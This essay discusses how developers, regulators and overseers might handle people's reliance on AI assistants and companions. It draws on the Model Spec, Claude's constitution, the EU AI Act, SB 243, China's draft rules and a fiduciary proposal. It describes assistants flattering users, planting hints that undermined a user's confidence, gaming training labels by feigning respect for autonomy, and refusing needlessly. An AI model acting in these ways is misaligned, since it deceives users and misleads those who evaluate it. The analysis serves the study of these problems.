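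Paternalism differs from legal moralism, the view that the state may prohibit conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. Suppose legislators want to ban romantic chatbots, saying that they harm lonely people. If good studies showed that the chatbots did no harm and the legislators still wanted the ban, protecting users would not be their real reason. They would have to argue that loving a machine is wrong and that the law should stop it.

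In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that such a system could hide its assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values and call this benevolent. But they also don't want it to satisfy every preference, appropriate or not.

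They answer that users and communities should decide what a system aims at. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. They accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one institution that decides for everybody.

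This approach would suit Carla, who has a goal and wants help with it, and it would leave Ana free to choose an assistant that does as she asks. It works less well for Ben. If the assistant has already convinced him that he can't write, he may authorise it to do all his writing and call that his higher-order goal. His authorisation can't settle the question until someone corrects that false belief. The approach also offers no guidance on which default the developer should pick for the many users who will never open the settings.

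Dividing oversight among many bodies makes it harder for one company or government to impose its values, but companies can still compete to be the most flattering. Some rules therefore have to apply to every company, and rules against deceiving users are the easiest to defend. A regulator can ban hints like the ones Ben received without taking a position on how Ana should settle a quarrel.

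## Choosing what to do and checking whether it worked

A ban on hints would protect future users, but the overseer also has to decide what to do for people already affected, such as Ben, who believes the hints he has read, and Carla, who still opens the assistant every Monday. It makes sense to start with the mildest measure that might work and go further only if it fails, which means deciding beforehand what would count as failure.

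### From a notice to a ban

Information is the mildest measure, and it seems to work best when it is specific. People who saw a chatbot's instructions shifted about half as far towards its position as people who didn't, while general warnings about flattery changed little. A specific notice for Ben would point to the hints in his own conversations. It has failed if he agrees with it and carries on as before, or pastes it into the assistant and asks whether it is true.

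A reflection prompt interrupts the user with a question, such as whether the last few messages sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic check-ins like those between people in a relationship, but only as an idea worth investigating. Some of the most dependent users in their data kept returning after saying they meant to act independently, so getting Carla to repeat her resolution may achieve little. When the assistant confirmed doubtful beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on, so an early question might do more good than a late one. The risk usually stayed level when users handed over decisions. If people dismiss the prompt within a second or complain of nagging, it isn't making them reflect.

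Limits that users set for themselves have better evidence, at least for social media, where they cut use by 16%. They are harder to build into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, ranks instructions by who gives them, and a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Under that rule, what Carla tells the chatbot on Monday overrides what she told it on Sunday. A school can set limits more easily because the company or institution that sets up an assistant outranks its users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a student tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and the tutor should keep giving hints. Carla needs a setting that gives her Sunday instruction the same protection. The limit has failed if she cancels it every week or opens a different app.

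Changing a default affects everyone who never opens the settings. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models in March 2026 to use fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". Carla finds it hard to stop when every reply ends with an offer like these. OpenAI did not report whether people ended their conversations sooner after the update. A default that asks users questions before writing a message would go further, and the developer should reconsider it if most users switch it off or type nonsense to get past the questions.

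An assistant can also return the decision to the user. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, OpenAI wants the model to say that only the user can decide, and to ask when things began to change. The assistants that Sturgeon and colleagues tested mostly expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by evading a simple question. For example, it might ask about a user's feelings when they only asked whether midnight is a good time to discuss money. Evasion can be dangerous in a crisis, such as when someone whose partner has become violent needs to know whom to call. Sharma and colleagues warn that putting empowerment first could do harm if it delays urgent help.

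Developers can change what they reward in training. This alters the assistant for everybody, and users can't easily undo it. The shopping chatbot trained on simulated outcomes led to far less regret than the one trained on immediate approval. But a model can also learn to appear to respect users' autonomy without doing so. If the software that labels its answers is as sensitive to wording as the software Sharma and colleagues used, the model might add "but you know best" and write the script as before. To catch this, the developer has to ask users whether they made the decision themselves, instead of relying on the same labels.

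Withdrawing or banning a product removes the choice altogether. The nearest thing to a trial is the two-week break from chatbots, which made people slightly less lonely, but those people had volunteered and knew when the break would end. A company that withdraws a feature can also wrongly conclude that its most dependent users have recovered, when they have only moved to a more permissive product and no longer appear in its data.

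### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and began to undo it within days. Few people can have come to rely much on that version in so short a time, and they got back the model they had used the week before. OpenAI later took GPT-4o itself away from ChatGPT users twice, in August 2025 and February 2026.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users, some of whom had talked to it for more than a year. They protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. When it announced the retirement of two other models in May, it gave users of one 30 days and users of the other 90. GPT-4o therefore got the shortest notice of the three, although its users were the most publicly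 attached. The August removal had given them some warning, however, and software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface after February.

The August protests prompted *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a study of people with AI companions. It drew on 13 interviews, a survey of 43 people, and nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners. Participants found the company's changes, such as retiring a model or adding safeguards, more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to recreate their companion's behaviour in a new model, and some moved theirs to another company's platform. Five of the 13 interviewees also had human partners. About half described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent and that this was a key reason a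 companion suited them.

The protests showed that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o and that losing it without warning hurt them. They also showed that a company can remove something its users have organised part of their lives around without consulting them. They didn't show whether the model was good for those users or whether the attachment was unhealthy, because people protest at losing harmful things as well as good ones. To find out, researchers would have had to ask the same people about their sleep and their friends before the switch and again some months later, when they could also ask whether people still missed the model.

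The protests also don't show how many people felt this way. OpenAI's figure is that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. When GPT-5 launched, only paying customers could choose a model, so the figure may partly reflect who had that option.

Withdrawing a model soon after release does less harm because people have had little time to depend on it. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had picked up an increase in flagged content. A company that wants to withdraw a model after a year should give long notice, let people keep their conversations, and follow up with those who leave.

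### What developers have written about reliance

OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec on 27 October 2025, between the protests and the retirement. The section forbids any relationship with the user that undermines their capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. If a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, OpenAI wants the assistant to answer warmly that this is fine as long as they don't withdraw from what matters in their life. OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to claim to understand the user better than other people could.

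OpenAI places this rule at the "root" level, where neither users nor outside developers can change it. Dora therefore can't consent to a ChatGPT companion that turns her against her friends. Most of OpenAI's other instructions sit at lower levels, partly to avoid paternalism. The rule is hard to apply because it concerns an effect that builds up over months, while its examples show single replies. An assistant could give the approved answer every time and still make friends seem like more effort, as the sycophantic assistant did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

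The rule is less clear in Ana's case. OpenAI wants the assistant to help people cope with the world "rather than overreaching and making decisions for them". OpenAI also wants it to push back when a request seems to be against someone's interests, but to respect their final decision, and Ana's final decision is to let the assistant decide. The most natural reading is that the assistant may write the apology she asks for but shouldn't tell her whether to leave her partner.

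OpenAI has since added principles for teenagers to the Model Spec, in December 2025, and more on teenagers' relationships with AI, in August 2026. OpenAI describes no change to the rule on real-world ties in either update. The August update also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter to Ben, who begins his requests by saying he can't write.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, relies more on judgement. Anthropic writes that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection," and gives the example of someone who wants a piece of code without learning to produce it. Ana's scripts pass this test, but Carla's reliance doesn't, because she has said she wants to write for herself, and Anthropic treats a wish to improve one's abilities as a reason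 to respond differently. If someone like Dora relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support.

Anthropic also considers needless refusal harmful and explains how a well-meant rule could produce it. Suppose developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this did the person no good. Claude might learn the general lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. This is a good argument against responding to dependence with a standard lecture. Anthropic accepts that if Claude uses judgement instead, outsiders will find a poor judgement harder to identify than a broken rule. Claude also has to guess what Ana would endorse, often from one conversation.

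Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as they intend, so someone has to check whether they do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that publishing the rules gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Such tests can show that an assistant gives the approved answer about a break-up, but not whether the user then decides for themselves or asks a different chatbot.

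### What the law requires

Companies can't rewrite statutes as they can their own rules. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

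The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion, because it covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. The hints could count as deceptive, and they changed what Ben did. Significant harm would be harder to show, because losing confidence in his love letters may not qualify.

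Krook thinks this difficulty is general. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but he doubts it will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, where each conversation seems insignificant. One of his examples is a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder. A regulator could identify that reply as harmful, but could not identify a single reply as the cause of a year of low mood. He therefore also considers data protection, consumer law and the rules on medical devices.

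California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, operators must also give break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that part. The final law protects users in danger but does little for a contented adult who depends on a chatbot.

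In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that treat dependence on human-like AI services as a problem in itself. Under the draft, providers may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They must assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when they find signs of addiction, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. A child needs a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion.

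| | Manipulation | Harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Central, except in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Must be significant, and actual or reasonably likely | Generally no defence, though the Act leaves room for lawful medical treatment |
| California's SB 243 | Not required | Mainly suicide, self-harm and harm to minors | Users get notices, but nobody asks their permission |
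| China's draft of December 2025 | Providers may not aim to control users' psychology | Includes dependence | Required from guardians of children who use emotional companions |

None of these rules would stop Ana from using scripts. The Chinese draft comes closest to treating her as a problem, because a provider that measures dependence by hours of use could not distinguish her from Carla.

### A duty of loyalty

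Some people want to regulate the relationship between chatbots and their users instead of particular techniques or harms. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes treating chatbots that act as advisers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, has a legal duty to act in a client's best interests, because the client depends on their expertise and can't easily check it. The duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbots, which answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty.

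Such a company would have to act in good faith for the user, protect what the user tells it and disclose conflicts of interest. Erickson suggests disclosing a conflict if a reasonable person would think the chatbot's owners, finances or political incentives compromised its advice. The company could still want people to use its product, but would have to put users' interests ahead of engagement.

This would fit Ben's case better than Article 5 does. An adviser who encourages a client's self-doubt and profits from it is disloyal, whether or not the damage is significant enough for European law to apply. Disclosure alone would probably help him less, because most notices have little effect.

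Ana might worry that a company with a duty to serve her best interests would decide for itself what they were. Erickson answers that a fiduciary should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. The company could tell a user about vaping and warn of the risks, but refuse to help with something illegal or highly unethical. In harder cases, it would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people. The harm to Ana is uncertain and gradual, and she could stop, so these criteria give a company little reason to refuse her.

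They give more weight to her partner, whom the duty of loyalty otherwise leaves out. A lawyer who represents one spouse in a divorce isn't there to be fair to the other. If an assistant owed loyalty to Ana alone, it might help her win quarrels she ought to lose. Any such duty would need to limit what the assistant may do to people outside the conversation.

### How often a detector would be right

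A fiduciary chatbot would have to detect when a user is in distress, and the Chinese draft requires providers to look for dependence. Both tasks depend on software that can identify these users accurately. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or 760 in a million. Suppose, using illustrative rates that nobody measured, that a detector catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

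| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 9,992 | 10,676 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 989,248 | 989,324 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 10,676 flags are right, or about 6%. The detector is good at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, but the conversations it shouldn't flag outnumber those it should by more than 1,300 to 1. For half its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%.

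The errors also add up for each person. If they are independent, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A provider that restricted accounts after a single flag would eventually restrict most of its regular users.

How the overseer may respond to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant checks a claim more carefully or asks one short question, about 10,000 people have a slightly slower conversation. If an employee reads each flagged conversation, the company invades the privacy of about 10,000 people to find 684, and the conversations are likely to be intimate. Contacting a relative or cutting someone off would need much stronger evidence, such as signs of a clear and immediate danger to life.

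A larger share of flags are correct when the problem is more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. With the same assumed error rates, about 89% of the flags from a detector for all of these would be correct. But most of those cases are moderate, and many involve people like Ana, who have done nothing that calls for a response. A correct flag shows that someone is delegating a lot or hearing doubtful claims confirmed, but not whether they mind.

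### Testing a change on everyone

Because detectors make so many mistakes, improving the assistant for everyone is often better than searching for the people it harms. To check a change, the developer can give it to a random half of users and compare totals between the two halves, without anyone reading an individual's messages.

Comparing the rate of disempowerment potential before and after a developer changes the assistant would be an unreliable way to tell whether the change worked. Sharma and colleagues saw disempowerment potential rise during 2025 and couldn't say why. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in the assistant. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent less feedback about those, so that a larger share of the feedback was about personal matters. A fall in the rate after such a change would be just as hard to explain.

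A random comparison needs a lot of conversations because the outcomes are rare. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. A developer would need roughly 260,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved this rate, at the usual significance level. A large company could collect that many within hours, but a school or clinic never could, so it must rely on the company's tests or on talking to its own users.

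The developer also has to choose an outcome that the change can't improve without helping users. Recorded regret would fall if users felt better about their messages, but also if the new version annoyed them so much that they stopped using it and no longer reported regret. The comparison should therefore include people who left. The developer could send them a short survey some weeks later, asking where they now go for advice and whether they are happy with what they sent.

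### Three decisions about the same messages

The user described at the beginning, who sends dozens of scripted replies and presses the thumbs up, could be Carla, Ben or Ana. The overseer should treat each differently.

Carla regrets the messages the assistant scripted for her, and on Tuesday she tells it that what she sent the night before "wasn't me". The assistant should offer her a limit while she wants one. From the next day, it would comment on her drafts but not write them, and she could cancel the limit on Sundays. The limit would apply only to her. After a month, the overseer should ask how she feels about the messages she wrote herself, because people regret their own messages too. If she regrets them as often as the scripted ones, the scripts weren't the problem and the limit was the wrong decision. It was also wrong if she has moved to another assistant or now avoids writing to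 her partner at all.

Ben never learned of the effects. The developer should remove the hints for everyone at once, since no user has a reason to want them. It should also show Ben the hints he received, tell him that they were not based on how well he writes, and let him choose again with the scripts still available. If he still chooses the scripts, that alone doesn't mean the decision failed. A few weeks later, the overseer should ask why he wants them. If he repeats the hints as his reason, telling him about them hasn't worked, and rereading his old messages with a friend might do more. If his partner says that the old messages really were hurtful, the overseer was wrong about Ben's writing but still right to remove the hints, because the assistant would have made them however well he wrote. If learning about the hints has left him more anxious and more reliant on the assistant, the developer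 told him badly and should change how it tells the next person.

Ana knowingly prefers to delegate, and the overseer should let her. The developer owes her honest answers and good notice before it changes or retires the assistant, and it can ask her every few months whether she still wants the arrangement. Leaving her alone would turn out to be a mistake if she found she could no longer write a message herself, or if her only reason for continuing was that the assistant had recommended it. It would also be worrying if she had agreed to let the assistant write to her partner and, without ever deciding to, was now letting it write to her friends and her boss. The overseer can also check too often. If Ana gives the same good reasons every time and has begun to find the question insulting, she should be able to turn the check-ins off.
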